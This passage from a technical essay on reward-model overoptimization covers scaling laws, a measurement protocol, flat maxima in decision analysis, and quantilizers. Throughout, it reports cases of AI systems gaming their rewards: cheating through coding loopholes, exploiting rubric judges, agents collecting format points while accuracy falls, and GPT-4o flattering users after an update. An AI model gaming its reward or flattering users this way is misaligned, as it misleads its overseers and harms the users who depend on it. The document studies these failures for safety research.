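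Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. On a set of rated summaries, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.017. Leaving out B raised the error to 0.031. They tested only up to 0.20 nats, barely more than the 0.19 or so that even best-of-2 reaches. A negative B shows diminishing returns, which can occur without a later peak.

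The true score also rises and then falls under direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, which adjust the policy directly from the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied three such methods to the Reddit summarization task, with seven penalty weights and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one. This score rose and then fell under all three methods, though the decline varied with model size. The smallest model's score began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss function.

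Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law with GPT-4's preferences, and found that the law had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning law, so the data don't show which of those two formulas is right.

The clearest recent replication is *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to answer medical and science questions and used GPT-4o mini to grade each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to separate test questions. The stronger judge was not used in training because it costs about 20 times as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical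 questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

Yang and colleagues argue that bias alone cannot make one judge's curve turn down while the other's rises. A judge that is always too harsh by the same amount only lowers its whole curve. But an error that grows as the policy's style changes could produce this pattern, and they ran each condition only once.

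Questions with checkable answers make it possible to measure performance without relying on a judge's opinion. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33% after 15, 30 and 45 training steps, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Accuracy seems to have peaked at or near the start of training, so stopping very early would have sacrificed little or no accuracy.

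### A protocol

These experiments suggest the following procedure for a team that wants to know what its own caution costs:

1. Fix the reference policy, the proxy and a set of test prompts that training never touches.
2. Choose one optimization method and vary its pressure in roughly even steps of √KL, from none to well past the suspected peak. For best-of-n, generate one large pool of answers per prompt. Aouad and colleagues used 128 prompts with 8,192 answers each.
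3. Score the answers at every setting with people, checkable solutions or a strong model that had no part in training. If the judge is a model, have people check a sample of its verdicts at high pressure as well as low.
4. Repeat the whole sweep with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports most of its results over eight seeds. Fit each seed separately, because averaging curves that peak in different places gives a lower, flatter peak than any of them really has.
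5. Fit a curve and see whether a different formula puts the peak somewhere else.
6. Draw prompts and seeds at random with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting peaks gives an interval for the peak's position and height. Resample whole prompts, not individual points on the curve, since neighboring points share the same prompts and often the same answers.
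7. Report the shortfall at each setting as a share of the peak gain:

$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{R_{\text{peak}} - R_{\text{setting}}}{R_{\text{peak}} - R_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Gold scores, win rates and accuracy have different units, and the share puts them on a common scale. In the invented example of the four kinds of summary, the peak gain is 6.92 − 5.25, or 1.67 points, which gives these shortfalls:

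| Draws (n) | True value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 5.25 | 100% |
| 4 | 6.63 | 17% |
| 10 | 6.92 | 0% |
| 100 | 6.33 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2.57 | 261% |

A shortfall above 100% means optimization left the policy worse than it started. The absolute gain belongs in the report too, because a 17% shortfall hardly matters if the whole gain is tiny.

### How the measurement goes wrong

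**Noisy peaks.** The optimizer's curse applies to checkpoints too, and it makes stopping early look worse than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true gain of 10 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring checkpoint will appear to have gained 11.5 points on average. A typical checkpoint will then appear to fall 13% short of the peak, although the real shortfall is zero. A simple remedy is to pick the peak checkpoint using half of the prompts and measure its gain on the other half.

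Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) partly guard against this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained creative-writing models against judge models of various sizes and rated about 47 snapshots per run with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The ratings are Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses in paired comparisons. They report both the best snapshot's rating and the average of the best five, which were 1736 and 1645 in their strongest run. The average is steadier, but it still uses snapshots picked for their high scores. Some runs had their highest rating at the last step in the data, so the true peak may come later, which would make the measured cost too low.

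If the gold judge makes the same errors as the proxy, its score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. The peak then appears too late and too high, which again exaggerates the quality lost by under-optimizing. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge came from the same model family as their proxies and supplied the labels that trained them. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the top-rated snapshot opened with the same line. They had found that judges giving only a verdict usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. But when another model judged the policies, the apparently better ones won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the ranking.

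A judge from a different company may not be enough. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three strong judges from different model families in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judges preferred the trained model when given the training rubric, but preferred the original model without it. The rubric had left out important kinds of failure, and a better grader using the same rubric could not make up for that.

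The gold score follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grows, the proxy score rises or holds steady, but the gold score jumps around. It is −0.52 for a single draw, 0.48 at n = 10, −0.34 from n = 100 to 1,000, and 0.55 at n = 30,000. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the correct answer at n = 10, "A sponge", below an answer about potholes at n = 30,000.

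Tests can easily miss rare disasters. If one answer in a thousand is disastrous, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If such failures become more common as optimization pressure increases, a curve that leaves them out overstates the loss from under-optimizing. Counting severe failures separately helps, as does searching for them deliberately.

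**KL divergence as a common scale.** Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and compared it with the ideal reweighting of the same answers at the same KL divergence. Measured by a separate reward model, DPO gained 0.021 points and the ideal reweighting gained 0.042. The KL budget at which one method peaks can therefore be too small or too large for another. Comparing methods by true score, each at its own peak, is safer. Some training software also logs the divergence per token, so the total for a 500-token answer is 500 times the logged value.

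### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decline in GPT-4o that the usual tests missed. On April 24 and 25, the company rolled out an update to the model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by that Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

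Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a general mechanism for such shifts. Stronger optimization tends to make an unwanted trait more common if the trait appears more often in the reference policy's high-scoring answers than in the rest.

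Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluations and A/B tests, and later called this the wrong decision.

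The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward, so they were a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI changed the mix of rewards instead of only optimizing a fixed one harder, so the episode doesn't provide a point on a curve like Gao and colleagues'. But it shows that a model can pass a company's evaluations and please its test users while getting worse in a way that nobody is measuring. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such problems based on testers' judgment, even when the A/B results look good.

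## When is the performance curve flat near its peak, and when is it not?

Both laws that Gao and colleagues fitted are very flat near the peak. A policy that goes 90% of the distance to the peak keeps 99% or more of the gain from optimization. The laws are flat there because the true score in those experiments is an average that changes smoothly with optimization pressure. Stopping equally short of the peak can lose much more of the gain when success depends on reaching a pass mark, getting a long series of steps right or finding one exceptional answer.

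### How much of the gain a retreat keeps

In both laws, the gain in true score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Let d* be the value of d at the peak and let x = d/d*, so that x = 0.9 means 90% of the distance to the peak. Best-of-n peaks at d* = α/2β, and putting d = xα/2β into its law gives

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)=\frac{x\alpha}{2\beta}\left(\alpha-\frac{x\alpha}{2}\right)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}\,x(2-x).$$

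The fraction α²/4β is the gain at the peak, so the policy keeps a share x(2 − x) of it. For reinforcement learning, α equals β(1 + ln d*), and the same substitution gives

$$d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)=\beta d^*\,x(1-\ln x).$$

Under reinforcement learning, the peak gain is βd* and the share of it achieved is x(1 − ln x). Neither this share nor the one for best-of-n contains α or β, so under either method a good proxy and a bad one give curves of the same relative shape. The loss under best-of-n is exactly (1 − x)², and near the peak the loss under reinforcement learning is about half that.

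| Distance d, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain lost, best-of-n | Gain lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | one tenth | 47% | 32% |
| 0.50 | one quarter | 25% | 15% |
| 0.71 | half | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.41 | double | 17% | 7.6% |
| 2.00 | four times | 100% | 39% |

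The flat stretch is very wide when measured in draws. Suppose best-of-n peaks at 1,000 draws, where the divergence is 5.9 nats. Half that divergence takes about 51 draws, so a designer who cuts the number of draws by 95% loses 8.6% of the gain. With 325 draws, the loss is 1%. It is also hard to go far past the peak by accident, because doubling the divergence would take about 370,000 draws.

Reinforcement learning can overshoot much more easily. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their law, stopping after half the steps needed to reach the peak loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice as many steps as needed loses 39%.

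This helps only a designer who knows roughly where the peak is, and the peak can move. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if a team trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons several times during a run. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Under these assumptions, k rounds raise the true score at distance d by βd ln k, so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. A team that goes from one round to two but still stops at the old distance is now halfway to the peak (x = 0.5) and misses 15% of the available gain.

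In these experiments, only the true score was flat near its peak. The proxy scores kept rising, unlike the reminder app's click count, which had a smooth peak. At high divergence, the proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line fitted the whole range poorly. Reducing d by 10% from the true peak therefore lowers the proxy's gain by about 10% but the true gain by 1% or less. A team that uses the proxy score to judge how much performance it loses by backing off will overestimate the loss at least tenfold.

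### Is it cheaper to stop too early or too late?

That depends on the scale used to compare the two errors:

| Size of the error | Best-of-n, too low / too high | Reinforcement learning, too low / too high |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the peak's d | 25% / 25% | 15% / 11% |
| Half of the peak's KL divergence | 8.6% / 5.1% | 4.8% / 2.4% |
| A factor of two in KL divergence | 8.6% / 17% | 4.8% / 7.6% |

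Under the law for reinforcement learning, moving a given distance in d below the peak lowers performance more than moving the same distance above it, while changing KL divergence by a given factor lowers performance more above the peak. All three rows describe the same curves, so someone could cite the bottom row to argue for caution or one of the others to argue for more training.

To choose which side to err on, a designer needs to know how likely the peak is to lie above or below the best guess, and by how much. The fitted laws don't contain that information.

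### Flat maxima in decision analysis

Decision analysts knew about flat peaks long before reward models existed. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, wrote that people had "rediscovered, with dismay, perhaps a dozen times" that the payoffs in their models barely change around the best decision. The dismayed people were experimenters who paid volunteers according to their answers, hoping to get the best answers they could. When the peak is flat, a careless volunteer earns almost as much as a careful one, so the payments give little reason to be careful.

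One of their examples is a volunteer who judges which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. After looking, the volunteer has some probability in mind that the first object is brighter, and says "first" if this probability is above a cutoff p. The best cutoff is 1/2. If all probabilities come up equally often, the average earnings in cents are

$$\tfrac12 + p - p^2,$$

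which is 0.75 at the best cutoff and about 0.69 at a cutoff of 1/4 or 3/4. Any cutoff between those two loses at most about 8% of the maximum. Even a volunteer who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses only 11%.

A forecaster's expected score is also flat near its peak under the quadratic scoring rule, a common way to reward probability estimates. The expected score falls by the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster states and the one they believe. Someone who is 70% sure of an event but reports 80% loses 0.01 from an expected score of 0.79.

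The 8% figure understates the careless volunteer's loss, however. Guessing without looking at the objects already earns half a cent, so looking adds at most a quarter of a cent, and a cutoff of 1/4 loses a quarter of that. Winterfeldt and Edwards suggest measuring losses against the range that skill can affect. The percentages for the two fitted laws are already measured this way, because they exclude the reference policy's score before any optimization. A policy with a high starting score can lose a quarter of its gain while its total score hardly changes.

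A small percentage loss can also be a large absolute loss. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the relative loss from a bad cutoff unchanged but makes the absolute loss a thousand times larger. A loss of 1% may be too small to notice in an experiment and still matter a great deal in a system that many people depend on.

Farming has some of the best examples of flat peaks outside the laboratory. *Flat-earth economics* (Pannell Discussions, 2006), by the economist David Pannell, describes an estimate of how much lime to spread on acidic soil in Western Australia. The most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes gave a payoff within 5% of the maximum. This range extends nearly twice as far above the best rate as below it in tonnes, but about equally far as a ratio, since the best rate is 1.5 times the lowest rate in the range and the highest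 is 1.6 times the best.

Pannell advises using this freedom to account for things such as risk or how much cash the farmer has available. Backing off from a proxy uses the same freedom to protect against the proxy's errors. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, a 1986 article in the *Journal of Forecasting*, similarly rejects the idea that flat maxima are a "curse of insensitivity" for people who build decision models. If several models perform about equally well, one can choose the one that is cheapest to develop and easiest to use.

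### When the best option is at a corner

Winterfeldt and Edwards limited their claim to choices from a continuum or from many closely spaced options. They wrote that the argument means little when there are only a few options. A few years later, the psychologist Gary McClelland showed how much this limit can matter. He was replying to researchers who had recommended giving every criterion equal weight in decisions with several criteria, arguing that exact weights make little difference.

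McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted that equal weighting often works for prediction, where the criteria tend to be positively correlated. Students with high test scores usually have good grades too, so almost any weighting ranks them in a similar order. But an admissions committee can easily judge applicants who are good or bad at both. The weights matter for the difficult applicants, who are strong on one criterion and weak on the other.

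How much errors in the weights matter depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the correct weights for two criteria are 0.6 and 0.4, but someone weights them equally. If the available options lie along a quarter circle, the chosen option still has 98% of the best possible value. In McClelland's example of a nearly straight trade-off, the same mistake lowers that figure to 88.7%.

On an exactly straight line, the best option is at one end, where everything goes to the more important criterion. The value falls steadily from 0.6 there to 0.4 at the other end, so moving one-tenth of the way along the line loses 3.3% of the best value. Linear problems always have a best solution at a corner like this, so backing off from it generally loses value in proportion to the size of the step, as it did at the pointed peak in the reminder example. The loss can still be small. With weights of 0.51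 and 0.49, even moving to the other end of the line loses only 4%.

When there are only a few options, the second best may be much worse than the best. McClelland uses the example of a study that helped a police department choose ammunition by two criteria: how well a bullet stopped an attacker and how unlikely it was to cause death or severe injury. Experts had rated 80 bullets, but only three of them could come out best under any weighting. If the correct weight for stopping power was 0.7, weighting the two criteria equally led to a bullet with only 65% of the best available value.

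A randomizing policy can still move gradually between three options by shifting probability from one to another. But its expected value changes in proportion to the probability it shifts, so the performance curve is a straight line that doesn't level off near the peak.

McClelland also found that in the ammunition example, someone who knew only which criterion mattered more, and gave it twice the weight of the other, always kept at least 88% of the best value. Someone who got the order wrong could lose more than a third of that value. So when the peak isn't flat, it is worth learning even a little about the true objective before deciding how far to back off.

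### Pass marks, long chains and rare answers

Even if quality has a smooth peak, performance can drop suddenly when people need a minimum level of quality. Suppose the quality of a program follows the best-of-n law, and the program passes its tests only if it has at least 98% of the peak quality. A policy that goes 86% of the distance to the peak passes, but one that goes 85% fails. Across many tasks with different pass marks, the pass rate changes smoothly, but it can fall much faster than quality does. If the pass marks are spread evenly between 90% and 100% of peak quality, a 1% loss of quality from the peak makes 10% of the tasks fail.

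Long tasks also magnify small losses in per-step accuracy. If every error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90% of 100-step tasks, while an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37%.

The curve is still flat at its peak in this case, but the flat part is narrower. If backing off reduces the reliability of a single step by a share (1 − x)², it reduces the reliability of a chain of m steps by about m(1 − x)² when the loss is small. The distance an agent can back off for a given loss is therefore proportional to 1/√m. On a 100-step task, stopping 1% short of the peak loses as much reliability as stopping 10% short would on a single step. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors will lose less, because one wrong step no longer ruins the task.

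Restraint can be most expensive when nearly all the value lies in rare, exceptional answers, as it may when a system searches for a new proof or a new drug. Suppose one answer in a thousand is a breakthrough and ordinary answers are worth nothing. Another one in a thousand is a convincing fake, also worth nothing, which the proxy scores even higher than a breakthrough. Best-of-n then delivers a breakthrough only if the draws contain at least one breakthrough and no fake, which has the probability

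$$0.999^n - 0.998^n.$$

This peaks at 25% with about 690 draws. Halving the draws loses 17% of the peak value, whereas it would lose 0.4% from the same peak under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted. Using one-tenth of the draws loses 75%, compared with about 5% under their law.

The performance curve is flat near its peak when many answers are fairly good, because a few draws are enough to find one and further draws bring only small improvements. It is not flat when only one answer in a thousand is worth having, since the chance of finding that answer at first grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. In that case, a designer who takes fewer draws to avoid answers that only appear good also gives up most of the rare answers that are very good. A team that measures only average quality on ordinary tasks could easily miss this loss and conclude that a tenth of the draws is enough.

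### Sudden changes in behavior

In the cases so far, the danger was that performance would drop steeply short of the peak, so backing off would sacrifice much of it. A steep drop past the peak makes backing off more valuable. Reinforcement learning can produce such a drop when a policy finds a different way to raise its score.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They varied the policies' capabilities, mainly by using neural networks of very different sizes. With five of the nine proxies, more capable policies achieved lower true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell suddenly, together with a change in behavior that they called a phase transition.

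In one task, neural networks controlled cars merging onto a highway. The true objective was to shorten the average journey, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived, and the average journey became longer.

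In most cases the proxy was strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, even in the situations that the trained policies produced. The true reward could also fall without the proxy score rising. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy control its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy score stayed about the same.

They concluded that extending a visible trend is not enough to predict such a change. They also tried to detect bad policies by how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. A smooth, flat curve before a drop like this gives a designer no evidence about what happens next. However, the experiments compare separately trained networks of different sizes, so they do not establish that a single policy would change as suddenly during training.

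*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the training of an agent that earned reward for correct answers, but also for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Reward and accuracy rose together at first. Later the reward held near 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was collecting the points for searching, citing and formatting. The paper dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302 but lists the lower accuracy at step 1000, so it is hard to tell how abrupt the change was.

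When such a change comes seems to depend on how much reward is available for honest work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed small language models that stopped exploiting a flaw in their reward, solved problems properly for a while and then resumed exploiting it. On easier problems, where correct solutions were more common, one of two models never went back. The experimenters also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to the exploit. A stopping point that is safe on easy problems may therefore be too late on hard ones.

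The onset of cheating is partly predictable. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small models solved programming problems and could cheat through one of two known loopholes. They defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions used the loophole. The rate of cheating before training did not determine the onset, since some models that rarely cheated at first reached it sooner than others that cheated more. The onset also differed between repeated runs with identical settings, so a stopping point that worked once might come too late the next time.

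Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how likely a model is to solve each problem, cheat on it or do something else, and how each training step changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, because the onset varied so much from run to run. Using the simulator to choose the order of the training problems let them train for almost twice as long before cheating took over.

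These results weaken the 2022 conclusion that sudden changes come with little warning, but only for loopholes researchers already know about and can detect. The onset is also not the true peak. Real performance may have been falling for a while by the time half of all solutions cheat, so a team that stopped at the predicted onset could still be too late.

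## How does a quantilizer limit the damage from a wrong objective?

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions, so it cannot make any action much more common than it is in that distribution. If the trusted distribution rarely leads to disaster, the quantilizer's risk of disaster is also limited, however wrong its proxy is. The designer doesn't have to predict when performance will start to fall. But the protection is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens very quickly if an agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately.

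### The definition and the bound

Taylor's quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability γ(a), a proxy U that scores the actions, and a fraction q. It works as follows:

1. Rank all actions by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined base probability reaches q. If the last action would take the total above q, keep only part of its probability.
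3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, with a probability equal to its kept base probability divided by q.

This is why a quantilizer with q = 0.1 writes gibberish 1% of the time in the invented summaries example. Gibberish makes up 0.1% of the base distribution. The quantilizer keeps all of it, fills the rest of the top tenth with wordy summaries, and divides the probabilities by 0.1. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution might produce.

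The central bound follows directly from step 3. The kept probability of an action is at most γ(a), so the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of choosing it is at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{E_\gamma[c]}{q}.$$

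The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is.

Suppose one base action in a million is disastrous and q is 1/1000. The risk of disaster is then at most one in a thousand, and it gets that high only if every disastrous action scores in the top thousandth. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the risk stays at one in a million. If q is lowered to one in a million, the bound rises to 100%, and the quantilizer might choose a disastrous action every time.

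A smaller q raises the proxy score but also raises the possible hidden cost. Suppose proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the average hidden cost is 1 point:

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 50 | 49 |
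| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 4.5 points of proxy score and 90 points of possible hidden cost. A designer who can estimate the average hidden cost of the base distribution can use this trade-off to choose q.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any rule that keeps expected hidden cost within 1/q times the base level, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

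To see why, suppose a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does. If the hidden cost fell entirely on that action, the rule would break the limit. So every acceptable rule must keep every action within 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible within those caps by giving the top-scoring action its maximum allowed probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

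In a 2016 essay, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor derived the same rule from Goodhart's law. The designer has an estimate of the true objective and knows only that the estimate isn't much too high on average across the base distribution. An adversary picks the worst true objective that fits this description. The designer's best response is to quantilize, or to do nothing if even the best quantilizer has a guaranteed value below zero.

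The theorem assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the proxy's errors are, so a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, even though those are often the ones a flawed proxy gets most wrong. In the summaries example, discarding the top 0.1% would remove all the gibberish. A designer who knew that errors gather at the very top could do better by cutting it off. Without that knowledge, cutting off the top lowers the proxy score and doesn't improve the guarantee, because the errors might just as well be in the remaining actions.

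The other main assumption is that hidden costs are never negative, which means that the proxy never underrates an action.

### Best-of-n has the same cap

Best-of-n with n = 1/q gives the same worst-case protection. It can choose an action only if that action is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the action's base probability. Best-of-1000 therefore also keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster at or below one in a thousand.

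The two methods use their allowance differently. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of the base distribution, and its average choice is at the 95th percentile. Best-of-10 has a 35% chance of drawing nothing from the top tenth, and its average choice is at the 91st percentile. For any action in the top tenth, the quantilizer is at least as likely to choose it as best-of-10 is. Best-of-n is thus somewhat safer if the worst actions have the highest scores. The summaries show how much this can matter:

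| Setting | Gibberish, quantilizer | Gibberish, best-of-n | True value, quantilizer | True value, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1, n = 10 | 1% | 1% | 6.93 | 6.92 |
| q = 0.01, n = 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 6.30 | 6.33 |
| q = 0.001, n = 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.00 | 2.57 |

At moderate settings, a quantilizer and best-of-n sampling perform almost identically. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer outputs only gibberish because gibberish fills the whole top thousandth, while best-of-1000 draws no gibberish in 37% of cases.

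One can also approximate a quantilizer by taking N draws and picking one at random from the m with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so no action becomes more than N/m times as likely as it is in a single draw. With 1,000 draws and a random pick from the top 100, the cap is 10. This takes a hundred times as many draws as best-of-10, which has the same cap, but it gives a higher proxy score.

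### When imitation or full optimization is better

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers a proxy that can underrate actions as well as overrate them. Carey writes true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated goal, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

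Which rule has the best guarantee depends on the limits of the hidden reward:

| Hidden reward of an action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | Its average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Full optimization or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − c, or the demonstrations' average proxy score − k |
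| No limit in either direction | Imitation | The demonstrations' average proxy score − k |

When c is zero, the first row is Taylor's original case. Even small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee a lot. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the possible loss is 10 points without hidden benefits and 19 points if an action can have up to 1 point of hidden benefit. The possible loss is larger because benefits may have offset harms in the demonstrations, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

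Suppose a clinic's proxy is the number of patients seen per hour, and its doctors sometimes do a slow check that occasionally catches a fatal illness. Their average hidden reward may look fine only because of those rare catches. A quantilizer that favors fast appointments could drop the check completely. If such benefits have no upper limit, then quantilizing guarantees no more than imitating the doctors or optimizing fully, whichever guarantees more. (Carey's theorem as printed puts the limit at the worse of those two guarantees, which can't be right, because a designer can simply choose the better one.)

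In the last row, any departure from imitation carries unlimited risk. It makes at least one action less common and another more common. The action that becomes less common might have an enormous hidden benefit, and the one that becomes more common might have an enormous hidden harm. The two could cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the new policy.

It is hard to say which row describes a real task. The first row fits best when a task is narrow and the main worry is rare harm. When an agent acts freely in the world, ordinary actions can have large effects, good or bad, and MIRI lists this among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly.

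### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in modified versions of three standard simulated tasks:

| Task | Proxy | True objective | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right a car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | How far a walking robot leans forward at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
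| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball | 380 |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction, which ranged from a half to a hundredth across the quantilizers. An imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the proxy. Carey trained each quantilizer with five random seeds.

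The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds only for the maximizer.

Quantilization worked best in Hopper, even though the theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where avoiding the bumper trick can't earn a hidden bonus. One likely reason is that Video Pinball had very little data for training a network. The top hundredth of its demonstrations is only 4 episodes, compared with about 38 in Hopper. Lowering q did not even raise the proxy score consistently in Video Pinball, so the networks were probably poor copies of the exact quantilizers that the bound applies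 to.

### Quantilizing when some rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a different guarantee, for an agent that chooses among states of the world instead of human-like actions. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. A maximizer would stay in the shower. The paper's quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

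Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the share of states with false readings. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common: at least a share 1 − δ of all states have a true reward of δ or more. At most ε/(1 − δ) of the listed states are then false, and even if those are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right).$$

This is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of the states have false readings, the agent gets at least about 0.94 on average, out of a maximum of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can end up with close to 0.

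The randomness helps because false rewards tend to be where a maximizer goes. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomness would achieve nothing if the false rewards were scattered by chance. They also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a quantilizing agent could give up about 20% of the observed score and choose among many ways of winning.

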